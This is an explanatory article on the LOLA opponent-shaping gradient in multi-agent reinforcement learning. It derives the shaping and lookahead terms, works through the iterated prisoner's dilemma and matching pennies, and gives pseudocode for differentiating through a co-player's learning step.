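# Differentiating through a co-player's learning step: the LOLA gradient and its estimation

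## What do self-interested learners do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma?

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) is a rule for training an agent alongside another agent that is also learning. It belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies programs that each adjust their behaviour to collect more reward. The usual method in that field treats the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. A LOLA agent instead calculates how the other agent is about to change and how its own behaviour would alter that change. This requires differentiating through the other agent's learning step, and most of the technical work on LOLA concerns what the resulting gradient does and how to estimate it from play.

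Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the rule in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* and first studied it on the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), a small game in which ordinary learners do badly. They call the other agent the "opponent" even when the two have interests in common, and later authors do the same.

### The game

Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). These are the payoffs in the LOLA paper, with agent 1's listed first:

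| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Agent 1 gets one more point by defecting, whatever agent 2 does: 0 instead of −1 if agent 2 cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if agent 2 defects. The same holds for agent 2, so both defect and get −2, although each would get −1 if both cooperated. Equivalently, each player starts at −2, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c = 1 and raises the other's by b = 2.

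Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, meaning the only pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing policy alone. Repeating the game can create other equilibria, because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. Rewards t rounds ahead are weighted by γ^t, with γ = 0.96 in the LOLA experiments. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interpret γ as modelling a small chance that the game stops after each round. With γ = 0.96, the game lasts 25 rounds on average. The weights 1, γ, γ², … also sum to 25, so multiplying a discounted total by 1 − γ = 0.04 gives an average reward per step.

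The best-known policy for this game is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Two tit-for-tat players each earn −1 per step, or −25 in total after discounting. Neither can do better by changing policy alone, so this is an equilibrium. A player who defects once gains one point, but the opponent retaliates in the next round, when the defector has returned to cooperating and gets −3 instead of −1. That loss of 2 points, discounted to 1.92, outweighs the gain. Defecting forever is worse still, with a total of −48. Both players always defecting is also an equilibrium, since cooperating with someone who never cooperates only loses points, and each player then earns −2 per step.

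These are two equilibria among infinitely many. The folk theorems show that, when players care enough about the future, almost any average payoff that exceeds what each could guarantee alone is an equilibrium outcome. Equilibrium theory therefore does not determine where a pair of learners will end up.

### Policies and their exact return

Foerster and colleagues give each agent a memory of one round, citing a 2012 result by William Press and Freeman Dyson that a player with a good one-round strategy can in effect limit the whole game to one round of memory. Each agent then faces five situations: the start of the game and the four possible outcomes of the previous round, CC, CD, DC and DD, with agent 1's move written first. A memory-one policy lists the probability of cooperating in each situation. In that order, tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) for agent 1 and (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) for agent 2.

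Each learner adjusts its policy parameters, written θ¹ for agent 1 and θ² for agent 2. These can be the five probabilities themselves. Zhao and colleagues instead let each parameter be any real number and convert it to a probability between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Two such policies make the game a Markov chain: the odds of the next joint move depend only on the last one. Write $\theta^1_s$ and $\theta^2_s$ for the two agents' cooperation probabilities in situation s. The odds of CC, CD, DC and DD in the next round are then

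$$\big(\theta^1_s\theta^2_s,\;\; \theta^1_s(1-\theta^2_s),\;\; (1-\theta^1_s)\theta^2_s,\;\; (1-\theta^1_s)(1-\theta^2_s)\big).$$

For the start of the game this row is the vector $p_0$. The rows for the four remembered outcomes, stacked, form the 4 × 4 transition matrix P. (The LOLA paper's appendix prints the third column with a sign reversed; LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, have it right.) After t further rounds the odds are $p_0^T P^t$. Agent 1's return, its expected discounted total, is the sum of these odds times the payoffs $r^1 = (-1, -3, 0, -2)$:

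$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, p_0^T P^t r^1 = p_0^T (I-\gamma P)^{-1} r^1 .$$

Agent 2's return $V^2$ has the same form with $r^2 = (-1, 0, -3, -2)$. The infinite sum converges to a closed form, like an ordinary geometric series, because γ is below 1 and each row of P sums to 1.

The closed form lets us differentiate the return directly, without simulating any games. Every entry of $p_0$ and P is a product of probabilities, and inverting a matrix takes only additions, multiplications and divisions, with a divisor that is never zero when γ < 1. The return is therefore a smooth function of all ten probabilities.

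### Why two naive learners defect

A gradient lists the rate at which a function changes with each of its inputs, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient ascent takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient and steps again. A naive learner does this with its own return:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2),$$

where δ is the step size. Agent 2 does the same with $V^2$ at the same moment. Each gradient holds the other agent's parameters fixed, although they are about to move. The announcement of LOLA, OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), remarked that a learner of this kind draws no distinction between another learning agent and a tree.

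If both agents start by cooperating with probability 0.5 in every situation, each receives an average of −1.5 per step. Agent 2's choices don't depend on what agent 1 did, so each time agent 1 cooperates instead of defecting, it lowers its own payoff by one point and gains nothing later. With the cooperation probabilities as parameters, agent 1's gradient is −1 for the opening move and −6 for each of the four probabilities that depend on the previous outcome. The −6 arises because the later rounds have a total weight of 24 and each outcome precedes a quarter of them. A gradient step of size 0.01 lowers the opening probability to 0.49 and the other four to 0.44. If agent 2 had kept its policy fixed, agent 1 would now receive about −1.44 per step. But agent 2 makes the same update, so both receive about −1.56. Further steps take them toward −2, below the −1.5 they started with.

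A self-interested agent does better by cooperating when its opponent reciprocates strongly enough. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) derives the exact condition for reactive policies, which respond only to the opponent's last move. Let p be the probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperated and q the probability after it defected. The difference r = p − q measures reciprocity. If agent 1 cooperates in a long-run share $x_1$ of rounds, agent 2 cooperates in a share $x_2 = q_2 + r_2 x_1$. Each unit of extra cooperation lowers agent 1's payoff by c directly and raises it by $b r_2$ through agent 2's response, so agent 1 gains only when $r_2$ exceeds c/b. With the LOLA payoffs, this threshold is 1/2. Discounting raises it slightly, to c/(γb) ≈ 0.52, because the reward for cooperating arrives a round later.

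A naive learner will learn to cooperate with a fixed tit-for-tat player, which has r = 1, but not with the coin-tosser, which has r = 0. It has no reason to become more reciprocal itself in order to influence the other agent, because its gradient leaves that influence out.

Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient formulas determine whether reciprocity can pass the threshold by accident while two identical reactive learners take tiny steps without discounting. The slopes in p and q are in the ratio q : (1 − p), so the pair moves along an arc of a circle centred on tit-for-tat (p = 1, q = 0). From p = q = 1/2, the arc runs down to q = 0 at p ≈ 0.29, so forgiveness disappears first and reciprocity never exceeds 0.29. Only pairs that start within a distance of 1/2 from tit-for-tat avoid full defection.

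In simulations, naive learners that start from random policies also mostly end up defecting. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, sorted 1,000 naive learners with random memory-one policies into 500 fixed pairs. Their version of the game pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The average payoff settled just above 1 because a small number of pairs ended up cooperating. A pair's initial policies matter more than how much it initially cooperates. Two unconditional cooperators learn to defect, while two tit-for-tat players, who behave identically at first, keep their policies.

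LaPorte and colleagues computed the gradient for a player facing a copy of itself, on a grid of 6,561 memory-one policies. The player gains by lowering all four of its cooperation probabilities at 3,269 of these policies, and by raising all four at only 1,424. The benefit of cooperation was ten times its cost, which favors cooperation far more than LOLA's ratio of two.

Foerster and colleagues found that randomly initialised naive learners usually end up defecting in every situation when trained with the LOLA payoffs and the exact return. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the result. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), two much larger learners, both built on language models and trained naively against each other, also converged to mutual defection.

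Selfishness alone does not explain defection. When McAvoy and colleagues reshuffled partners before every learning step, the same selfish rule led the whole population to full cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin got nearly full cooperation in a large population whose members learned at different speeds, because the slow learners were still reciprocating after the fast ones had turned to defection. Both results depend on having a population, so a fixed pair needs another source of reciprocity.

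### Derivatives of a learning step

LOLA uses a second derivative, which measures how a slope changes. A function of several variables has one second derivative for every pair of inputs, and together they form a matrix called the Hessian. LOLA uses the entries that pair a parameter of agent 1 with one of agent 2. These cross-derivatives measure how the slope that agent 2 is about to climb would change if agent 1 changed its policy.

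Working out such quantities by hand is slow and error-prone, so researchers use automatic differentiation. Any numerical program is a chain of elementary operations such as additions, multiplications and logarithms. Each has a known derivative, and the chain rule combines these derivatives as the program runs. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, distinguish this from two older methods. Numerical differentiation changes one input at a time by a small amount and measures the effect, which is impractical with millions of parameters and loses accuracy to rounding. Symbolic differentiation manipulates formulas, which can grow exponentially long. Automatic differentiation computes derivatives to machine precision, using a small constant multiple of the computation needed to run the program itself.

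The code that computes a gradient is a chain of elementary operations, so a second pass can differentiate it too. Differentiating through a learning step means computing a gradient, taking a step along it, evaluating the objective at the new parameters, and differentiating the whole sequence with respect to the old parameters. *Higher-order derivatives*, a documentation page for the Python library JAX, shows how to do this in a few lines.

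Stop-gradient lets a programmer use a quantity in a calculation without differentiating through it. It returns its input unchanged, but its derivative is zero. In an example from JAX, x² at x = 3 has the value 9 and the derivative 6. With a stop-gradient around x, the value is still 9 but the derivative is 0.

### What LOLA changes

OpenAI announced LOLA in September 2017 as joint work with the University of Oxford. Its authors are Jakob Foerster, Richard Chen, Maruan Al-Shedivat, Shimon Whiteson, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch. A naive learner does gradient ascent on $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$. A LOLA learner instead uses $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$, its return after the opponent has taken one naive step $\Delta\theta^2$. That step depends on θ¹, because agent 2's gradient depends on agent 1's policy, and LOLA differentiates through this dependence. The agent is still selfish,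 since its objective has no term for the opponent's welfare, and nobody programs tit-for-tat into it. According to the retelling in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had seen ordinary learners defect repeatedly and were surprised when LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat on their own.

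## How is LOLA's lookahead gradient derived?

Written out in full, the objective that a LOLA learner climbs is

$$V^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),\qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

Agent 2's naive step Δθ² is called the lookahead step, and the lookahead rate η is the step size that agent 1 assumes for it. To compute this objective, agent 1 must know both return functions and agent 2's current parameters. Foerster and colleagues assume that it does in the version with exact gradients.

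### From the objective to three terms

Write ∇₁ and ∇₂ for the gradients with respect to θ¹ and θ². If agent 2's step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives a good approximation of the return after it, by extending the current slope in a straight line:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\;\approx\;V^1+(\Delta\theta^2)^T\,\nabla_2V^1\;=\;V^1+\eta\,(\nabla_2V^2)^T\,\nabla_2V^1 .$$

Everything after the ≈ sign is evaluated at the current parameters. The added term is the dot product of ∇₂V², the direction in which agent 2 is about to move, and ∇₂V¹, the direction in which agent 2 could move to help agent 1 most. It is positive when agent 2's learning step is about to help agent 1 and negative when it is about to hurt agent 1.

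Both vectors change when agent 1 changes its policy, so differentiating the product takes the product rule. For agent 1's i-th parameter,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta^1_i}\sum_j \Delta\theta^2_j\,\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial\theta^2_j}
=\sum_j \Delta\theta^2_j\,\frac{\partial^2V^1}{\partial\theta^1_i\,\partial\theta^2_j}
+\sum_j \frac{\partial\Delta\theta^2_j}{\partial\theta^1_i}\,\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial\theta^2_j}.$$

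The last sum contains the derivative of the opponent's learning step. The step is η times a gradient, so its derivative is η times a second derivative:

$$\frac{\partial\Delta\theta^2_j}{\partial\theta^1_i}=\eta\,\frac{\partial^2V^2}{\partial\theta^1_i\,\partial\theta^2_j}.$$

Let ∇₁₂V stand for the cross-derivative of a return V, a matrix with one row for each of agent 1's d₁ parameters and one column for each of agent 2's d₂. The full gradient is then

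$$\underbrace{\nabla_1V^1}_{\text{own gradient}}\;+\;\underbrace{\eta\,\nabla_{12}V^1\;\nabla_2V^2}_{\text{middle term}}\;+\;\underbrace{\eta\,\nabla_{12}V^2\;\nabla_2V^1}_{\text{shaping term}} .$$

Each matrix is d₁ × d₂ and multiplies a vector of length d₂, so all three terms are vectors of length d₁, the same length as θ¹. In the IPD, d₁ = d₂ = 5. The LOLA paper prints the shaping term with the vector first and transposed, but the shapes only match if the vector goes on the right, as above. Papers that minimise losses use the same formula with L = −V.

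The own gradient is the slope that a naive learner follows, with agent 2 standing still.

The middle term corrects that slope for the learning step agent 2 is about to take. Agent 2's parameters will shift by η∇₂V², and ∇₁₂V¹ converts that shift into a change in agent 1's slope. If agent 2 is about to become less reciprocal, for example, cooperation will soon benefit agent 1 less, so the middle term lowers agent 1's slope toward cooperating. With this term, agent 1 only anticipates agent 2's step, taking it as given and adapting to it.

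The shaping term accounts for agent 1's influence on agent 2's learning step. ∇₂V¹ gives how much agent 1 would gain from a change in each of agent 2's parameters, and ∇₁₂V² gives how much each of agent 1's parameters changes agent 2's gradient. Their product is the direction in which agent 1 should change so that agent 2's self-interested step benefits agent 1 more. The term vanishes if agent 1 has no influence on agent 2's gradient, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where agent 2 gains one point by defecting whatever agent 1 does. Both cross-derivatives are then zero, and the formula reduces to naive learning.

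Matching pennies, a zero-sum game with one parameter per agent, makes a quick check. Each agent shows heads or tails. Agent 1 wins a point if they match, and agent 2 wins it if they differ. The parameters x and y measure how far agents 1 and 2, respectively, lean toward heads, from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads). The returns are V¹ = xy and V² = −xy. We use x = 0.4, y = 0.8 and η = 0.5.

- The own gradient is y = 0.8.
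- Agent 2's slope is −x, so its next step is −0.2. The cross-derivative of V¹ is 1, which makes the middle term −0.2.
- The cross-derivative of V² is −1 and agent 1's return has slope x = 0.4 in agent 2's parameter. The shaping term is 0.5 × (−1) × 0.4 = −0.2.

The total is 0.4, half the naive slope, because agent 2 is about to lean away from heads and will lean away further if agent 1 leans more toward heads. Direct calculation gives about the same slope. When x rises from 0.4 to 0.41, the value agent 2 moves to falls from 0.6 to 0.595 and agent 1's payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.24395, a gain of about 0.4 per unit of x.

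### The two step sizes

Agent 1 multiplies the whole gradient by its own step size δ and adds it to θ¹, so both corrections carry the factor δη. Letcher (2018), in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, points out that the corrections almost disappear if agent 1 sets η to the opponent's true step size and both agents learn slowly. With δ = η = 0.01, the corrections carry a factor of 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for the own-gradient term, so the learner is nearly naive. Letcher therefore suggests treating η as a free setting and making it larger, for instance 1. The lookahead step then exaggerates the opponent's next update so that the agent's influence on the opponent has a meaningful effect on the gradient.

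### Which terms each rule keeps

Different papers use "LOLA" for different gradients. Foerster and colleagues omitted the middle term from their original rule because they wanted the correction to focus on shaping the direction of the opponent's learning. They left the effect of including that term to future work. In code, omitting it amounts to placing a stop-gradient around ∇₂V¹.

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) restored the middle term, partly because newer implementations already contained it. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) had introduced a way to estimate higher derivatives from sampled play, and its version of LOLA differentiates the return after the opponent's step as a whole, which produces both corrections. Letcher and colleagues also needed the middle term for a more stable variant of the rule. The middle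 term contains the opponent's step itself, so it fades as the opponent stops moving, whereas the shaping term contains only the step's derivative and can persist.

Removing the shaping term and keeping the middle one gives LookAhead, which predates LOLA. Zhang and Lesser (2010) derived it in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* for games with two players and two actions, where a single probability describes each player's strategy. Each player forecasts the other's strategy after a short gradient step, computes the slope of its own payoff at the forecast, and moves along that slope. It treats the forecast as a fixed number and does not differentiate through it. In these games a player's slope is a linear function of the other's probability, so using the forecast changes that slope by exactly the middle term. Letcher independently derived the same rule while trying to fix LOLA's instability,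 and named it lookahead.

With sg[·] for stop-gradient, the three rules are:

| Rule | Objective that agent 1 differentiates | Correction to its own gradient |
|---|---|---|
| LookAhead | $V^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+\mathrm{sg}[\Delta\theta^2])$ | $\eta\,\nabla_{12}V^1\,\nabla_2V^2$ |
| Original LOLA | $V^1+(\Delta\theta^2)^T\,\mathrm{sg}[\nabla_2V^1]$ | $\eta\,\nabla_{12}V^2\,\nabla_2V^1$ |
| LOLA with both terms | $V^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$, no stop-gradient | the sum of the two |

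For LookAhead and for LOLA with both terms, the corrections in the table are accurate to first order in η.

Letcher and colleagues also define a partial stop-gradient, which multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1. Setting p = 0 gives LookAhead, and setting p = 1 gives LOLA with both terms.

LOLA and LookAhead are easy to confuse because their formulas differ only by the shaping term. Schäfer and Anandkumar claimed in 2019 that a simplified form of their method, competitive gradient descent, coincides with LOLA. Willi, Letcher and colleagues proved in *COLA* (2022) that this simplified form coincides with LookAhead instead. The missing shaping term matters in the IPD, where LookAhead learners mostly defect.

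The middle and shaping terms are equal if the two returns sum to a constant, as in matching pennies above, because then ∇₁₂V² = −∇₁₂V¹ and ∇₂V¹ = −∇₂V², and the minus signs cancel. They are also equal if the agents have identical returns. Letcher uses both equalities to simplify the rule that includes both terms. The equalities also make original LOLA and LookAhead the same rule in every two-player game of pure conflict or pure common interest, so the two can differ only in games that mix conflict and common interest, such as the IPD. The LOLA paper's other matrix game, iterated matching pennies, is zero-sum, so LOLA's good results there with exact gradients are not evidence that shaping works better than plain anticipation.

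### Taylor expansion or direct differentiation

The derivation above approximated the objective first and differentiated afterwards. An agent can also differentiate the return after the step directly. Let θ̃² = θ² + Δθ² be the opponent's parameters after its step. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_1\Big[V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\Big]=\nabla_1V^1(\theta^1,\tilde\theta^2)+\eta\,\nabla_{12}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)\;\nabla_2V^1(\theta^1,\tilde\theta^2).$$

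There are only two terms because agent 1's own gradient is now evaluated at the opponent's updated parameters. Expanding it around the old parameters gives the original own gradient plus the middle term.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) generalises this split to any opponent whose behaviour depends on an internal state that it updates by a differentiable rule. The learner's gradient then has a direct term and a shaping term, which is the derivative of the updated state multiplied by the learner's sensitivity to that state. In LOLA, the state is θ² and the rule is a gradient step, so the shaping term contains a second derivative. The paper also applies the formula to an opponent's beliefs about a hidden role, which the opponent updates by Bayes' rule. This case needs no second derivatives.

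The three-term Taylor gradient and the direct gradient are identical if V¹ is linear in θ², as it is in a single-round game whose parameters are the action probabilities. V¹ is not linear in the IPD, where the return involves a matrix inverse, and it usually isn't when a sigmoid converts the parameters to probabilities. The two gradients then differ by an amount proportional to η², which is negligible for a small look-ahead rate. Original LOLA omits the middle term, so its difference from the direct gradient is larger, proportional to η.

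At large η the straight-line approximation can be inaccurate. Doubling η doubles the predicted change in return, but actual returns in these games have an upper limit. Willi and colleagues compared the Taylor and direct versions on a set of small games and saw different behaviour only in Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each would rather the other swerved. At high look-ahead rates, learners using the Taylor version crashed, while those using the direct version swerved.

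Papers on LOLA use "exact" in two senses. Willi and colleagues call the direct version, which doesn't use the Taylor expansion, "exact LOLA". In the original paper, "exact" means that the agent computes its derivatives from the closed-form return instead of estimating them from play, and that version still uses the Taylor expansion.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent estimates its gradient from sampled games and treats the other agent as part of the environment, so the estimate has no explicit dependence on θ¹ that a program could differentiate. Foerster and colleagues therefore expanded the return and derived the second-order term by hand. The expansion limited them to a single opponent step, while the direct version can account for several.

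### The update as a program

When the returns have a closed form, as in the IPD, automatic differentiation can compute all the required derivatives. In the pseudocode below, `grad_2` means the gradient with respect to a function's second argument.

```
# One exact-gradient LOLA update for agent 1
# Inputs: theta1, theta2, return functions V1 and V2,
#         step size delta, look-ahead rate eta

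function opponent_step(a):
    return eta * grad_2(V2)(a, theta2)

function objective(a):
    return V1(a, theta2 + opponent_step(a))

theta1_new = theta1 + delta * grad(objective)(theta1)
```

Agent 1's parameters, `a`, appear in `objective` both as agent 1's own policy and inside the opponent's step. Differentiating the second appearance produces the shaping term.

Changing one line gives the other rules. For LookAhead, the objective becomes

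```
V1(a, theta2 + stop_gradient(opponent_step(a)))
```

and for original LOLA it becomes

```
V1(a, theta2) + dot(opponent_step(a), stop_gradient(grad_2(V1)(a, theta2)))
```

If agent 2 is also a LOLA learner, the program computes both agents' updates from the current parameters before changing either agent, swapping the roles for agent 2's update. To look several steps ahead, the program replaces `opponent_step` with a loop that recomputes agent 2's gradient after each step, and it differentiates through the whole loop.

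None of these versions builds the cross-derivative matrix. For a fixed vector v of length d₂, the product ∇₁₂V²·v is the gradient of the scalar v·∇₂V² with respect to θ¹, so a second pass of automatic differentiation computes it directly.

### More than two players

With n agents, agent i looks ahead at everyone else's step:

$$V^i\big(\theta^i,\;\{\theta^j+\eta\,\nabla_jV^j\}_{j\neq i}\big)\;\approx\;V^i+\eta\sum_{j\neq i}(\nabla_jV^i)^T\,\nabla_jV^j .$$

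Differentiating as before gives each opponent its own middle term and its own shaping term:

$$\nabla_iV^i+\eta\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\nabla_{ij}V^i\;\nabla_jV^j+\nabla_{ij}V^j\;\nabla_jV^i\Big),$$

where ∇ᵢⱼ is a matrix with dᵢ rows and dⱼ columns. Foerster and colleagues remark that their derivation carries over to any number of agents, and Letcher writes it out. Agent i may also assume a different look-ahead rate for each opponent, which puts a separate ηⱼ inside the sum.

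The sum adds each opponent's effect separately. If agent i's return also depends on how two opponents' moves combine, that joint effect is proportional to η², and the Taylor version omits it. The direct version includes it because it evaluates the return with all the opponents at their new positions.

### When the opponent's response arrives

The objective contains an inaccuracy about time. It treats agent 2's next step as a response to the parameters that agent 1 is still choosing. When both agents update simultaneously, agent 2 cannot respond that fast. Numbering the updates by t and letting agent 2 be a naive learner with step size η,

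$$\theta^2_{t+1}=\theta^2_t+\eta\,\nabla_2V^2(\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t),\qquad
\theta^2_{t+2}=\theta^2_{t+1}+\eta\,\nabla_2V^2(\theta^1_{t+1},\theta^2_{t+1}).$$

Agent 1's choice of θ¹ₜ₊₁ at time t first affects agent 2's step at the next update. In the matching-pennies example, agent 2's current step is −0.2 whether or not agent 1 moves from 0.4 to 0.41. If agent 1 does move, agent 2's step changes to −0.205 at the next update.

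LookAhead models the timing correctly because its stop-gradient treats the current step as already settled. Letcher defends LOLA's version as an approximation. If the agents move only a little between updates, the cross-derivative at time t is close to its value at t + 1, and the shaping term roughly measures agent 1's influence on the following step. This defence is weaker when the agents' actual steps are large, because the gradient that agent 1 tried to influence may have changed by the time agent 2 follows it. Raising η only inside agent 1's calculation does not cause this problem, but it makes the forecast step longer than the real one.

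The same formula makes two further assumptions. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* notes that LOLA accounts only for the immediate effect on the opponent's updates, so a change that would pay off after fifty updates is valued only for its effect on the next one. The formula for Δθ² also assumes a naive opponent, which is false whenever two LOLA agents learn together. Replacing that formula with LOLA's own update gives higher-order versions of the rule, but each agent still models the other as one order simpler than itself.

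## Why does the extra term push the opponent toward cooperation?

The shaping term multiplies agent 1's effect on agent 2's gradient by the change in agent 1's return as agent 2's parameters change. The term doesn't explicitly reward cooperation, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it favours reciprocity. We can work out why by hand in a two-round game.

### One round

Let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 cooperate. With the LOLA payoffs, a single round gives

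$$V^1=-2-p+2q,\qquad V^2=-2-q+2p .$$

Neither return contains the product pq, which is why both cross-derivatives are zero here and LOLA reduces to naive learning.

The exact zero depends on these payoffs. In general, the cross-derivative of V² is agent 2's payoff for mutual cooperation, plus its payoff for mutual defection, minus its payoffs for the two outcomes in which only one agent cooperates. Here that is −1 − 2 − (−3) − 0 = 0. Many textbooks instead use payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Then V² = 1 − q + 4p − pq, and the cross-derivative is −1. Agent 2 gains one point by defecting against a defector but two by defecting against a cooperator, so agent 1's cooperation makes defection more tempting. The shaping term is −η(4 − p), which pushes agent 1 further toward defection. In a single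 round, then, looking ahead does not encourage cooperation and can discourage it.

### Two rounds

Now let agent 2 move in round 1 and agent 1 reply in round 2. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q. Agent 1 cooperates with probability a if agent 2 cooperated, and with probability b if it defected. (Earlier, b was the benefit of cooperation; from here on it is this probability.) We fix the other two moves, agent 1's in round 1 and agent 2's in round 2, at defection. Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 2, so

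$$\begin{aligned}
V^1&=-2-2\gamma+2q-\gamma\,[qa+(1-q)b],\\
V^2&=-2-2\gamma-q+2\gamma\,[qa+(1-q)b].
\end{aligned}$$

The bracket is the chance that agent 1 cooperates in round 2. Differentiating with respect to q gives each agent's stake in agent 2's choice:

$$\frac{\partial V^2}{\partial q}=-1+2\gamma(a-b),\qquad
\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial q}=2-\gamma(a-b).$$

Agent 2's slope depends only on the difference a − b, which measures how strongly agent 1 reciprocates. Its derivatives with respect to a and b are the cross-derivatives that LOLA needs, +2γ and −2γ. Agent 1's own slopes are −γq for a and −γ(1 − q) for b, both negative or zero, because cooperating in the last round only costs it points. Adding the shaping term to them gives the original LOLA gradient:

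$$\begin{aligned}
\text{for } a:&\quad -\gamma q+2\gamma\eta\,[2-\gamma(a-b)],\\
\text{for } b:&\quad -\gamma(1-q)-2\gamma\eta\,[2-\gamma(a-b)].
\end{aligned}$$

The term in square brackets is always at least 2 − γ = 1.04, because agent 1 always gains when agent 2 cooperates more. The shaping term therefore raises a and lowers b at every policy, so agent 1 learns to reward cooperation and withhold the reward after defection.

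Suppose a = b = q = 1/2 and γ = 0.96. The update changes a by δ(−0.48 + 3.84η) and b by δ(−0.48 − 3.84η), where δ is the step size. A naive learner, with η = 0, lowers both equally. Once η exceeds 0.125, a rises while b falls. Agent 2's slope is still −1 at this point, so it continues to defect more. Its gradient turns toward cooperation only when a − b exceeds 1/(2γ) ≈ 0.52, the same threshold as in Wolfe and Plotkin's condition for the repeated game.

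Here are the first few updates with η = 0.3 and a step size of 0.1 for both agents:

| Updates | a | b | q | Agent 2's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.40 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.34 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.33 | +0.28 |

After three updates agent 2 gains by cooperating, and from then on ordinary self-interest raises q. If agent 1 is naive instead, q falls to zero after six updates. By then a has dropped to 0.35, so even after b reaches zero, the difference between a and b is too small for agent 2 to gain by cooperating.

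The threshold of 0.125 is specific to this game and parameterization. If a sigmoid produces the probabilities, each derivative at 1/2 shrinks by a factor of four, so a starts to rise only when η exceeds 2. Zhao and colleagues showed that reparameterizing the policy can also change what LOLA learns. An invertible linear transformation of the policy parameters was enough to stop it from learning tit-for-tat.

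### The same signs in the full game

We can also work out the gradient by hand for the repeated game, which has more situations, when both agents choose by coin toss. Agent 2's five situations have total discounted weights W of 1 for the opening and 6 for each of the others. If agent 2 cooperates more in one of them, agent 1 gains 2W. If agent 1 rewards that cooperation more in one of the situations that can follow, the slope of agent 2's return with respect to cooperating rises by γW. Multiplying these two effects gives 2γW², and summing over the five situations gives 2 × 0.96 × (1 + 4 × 36) = 278.4.

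The shaping term for cooperating is therefore +278.4η after CC and DC, the outcomes in which agent 2 cooperated, and −278.4η after CD and DD. These signs match tit-for-tat except on the opening move, where the term is zero. Agent 1's own slope is −6 after each outcome, so agent 1 begins to reward cooperation once η exceeds about 0.022. Influence is stronger than in the two-round game because both agents' choices affect many rounds.

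Experiments show a similar dependence on η. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) trained pairs of LOLA learners with a true step size of 1 and look-ahead rates from 0.1 to 100. In his main experiment, the agents play a single prisoner's dilemma but can predict each other's moves, so one can respond to the other without a second round. The pairs defected like naive learners at low rates, almost always cooperated at a rate of about 3, and cooperated less reliably at much higher rates. In the infinitely repeated game, mutual cooperation was the most likely outcome for rates between roughly 1 and 10. Hutter describes the learned behavior as a tit-for-tat-like offer that gives the opponent a reason to cooperate and leaves little room for exploitation.

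In the two-round game, agent 1 needs the shaping term to keep offering the reward even after the offer has worked. When agent 2 always cooperates, agent 1's own slope in a is −0.96, so a naive agent 1 would start to withdraw the reward. Hutter also saw reciprocity decay between naive learners, but for a different reason. He started them close to a reciprocal policy, with each response about 95% likely. They cooperated at first, but cooperation began to fall after a few hundred steps. Against a reciprocator, a naive learner does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, which gives the other side less reason to reciprocate. LOLA learners that started from the same policy were still cooperating after 1,000 steps.

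### The rule in terms of past gains and losses

In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is how much better its expected result is than the agent's average result in that situation. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) proves that LOLA's shaping term can be written as a sum of products of the two agents' advantages. The proof assumes a convenient parameterisation of the opponent's policy, in which the gradients of its log-probabilities are perpendicular and of unit length.

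Their own algorithm uses a similar product. It multiplies agent 1's past advantages by the advantage that agent 1's current action gives agent 2. If the product is positive, the action becomes more likely. Applied to the two-round game, the rule gives four cases:

| Agent 2's move | Effect on agent 1 | Agent 1's reply | Effect on agent 2 | The reply becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | good | Cooperates | good | more likely |
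| Cooperates | good | Defects | bad | less likely |
| Defects | bad | Cooperates | good | less likely |
| Defects | bad | Defects | bad | more likely |

The top two rows raise a and the bottom two lower b, in agreement with the signs above. This is ordinary reciprocity, in which agent 1 returns good for good and bad for bad. As the derivative shows, reciprocity benefits agent 1 because agent 2 will learn from these replies and change what it does next.

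### How much agent 1 has to give

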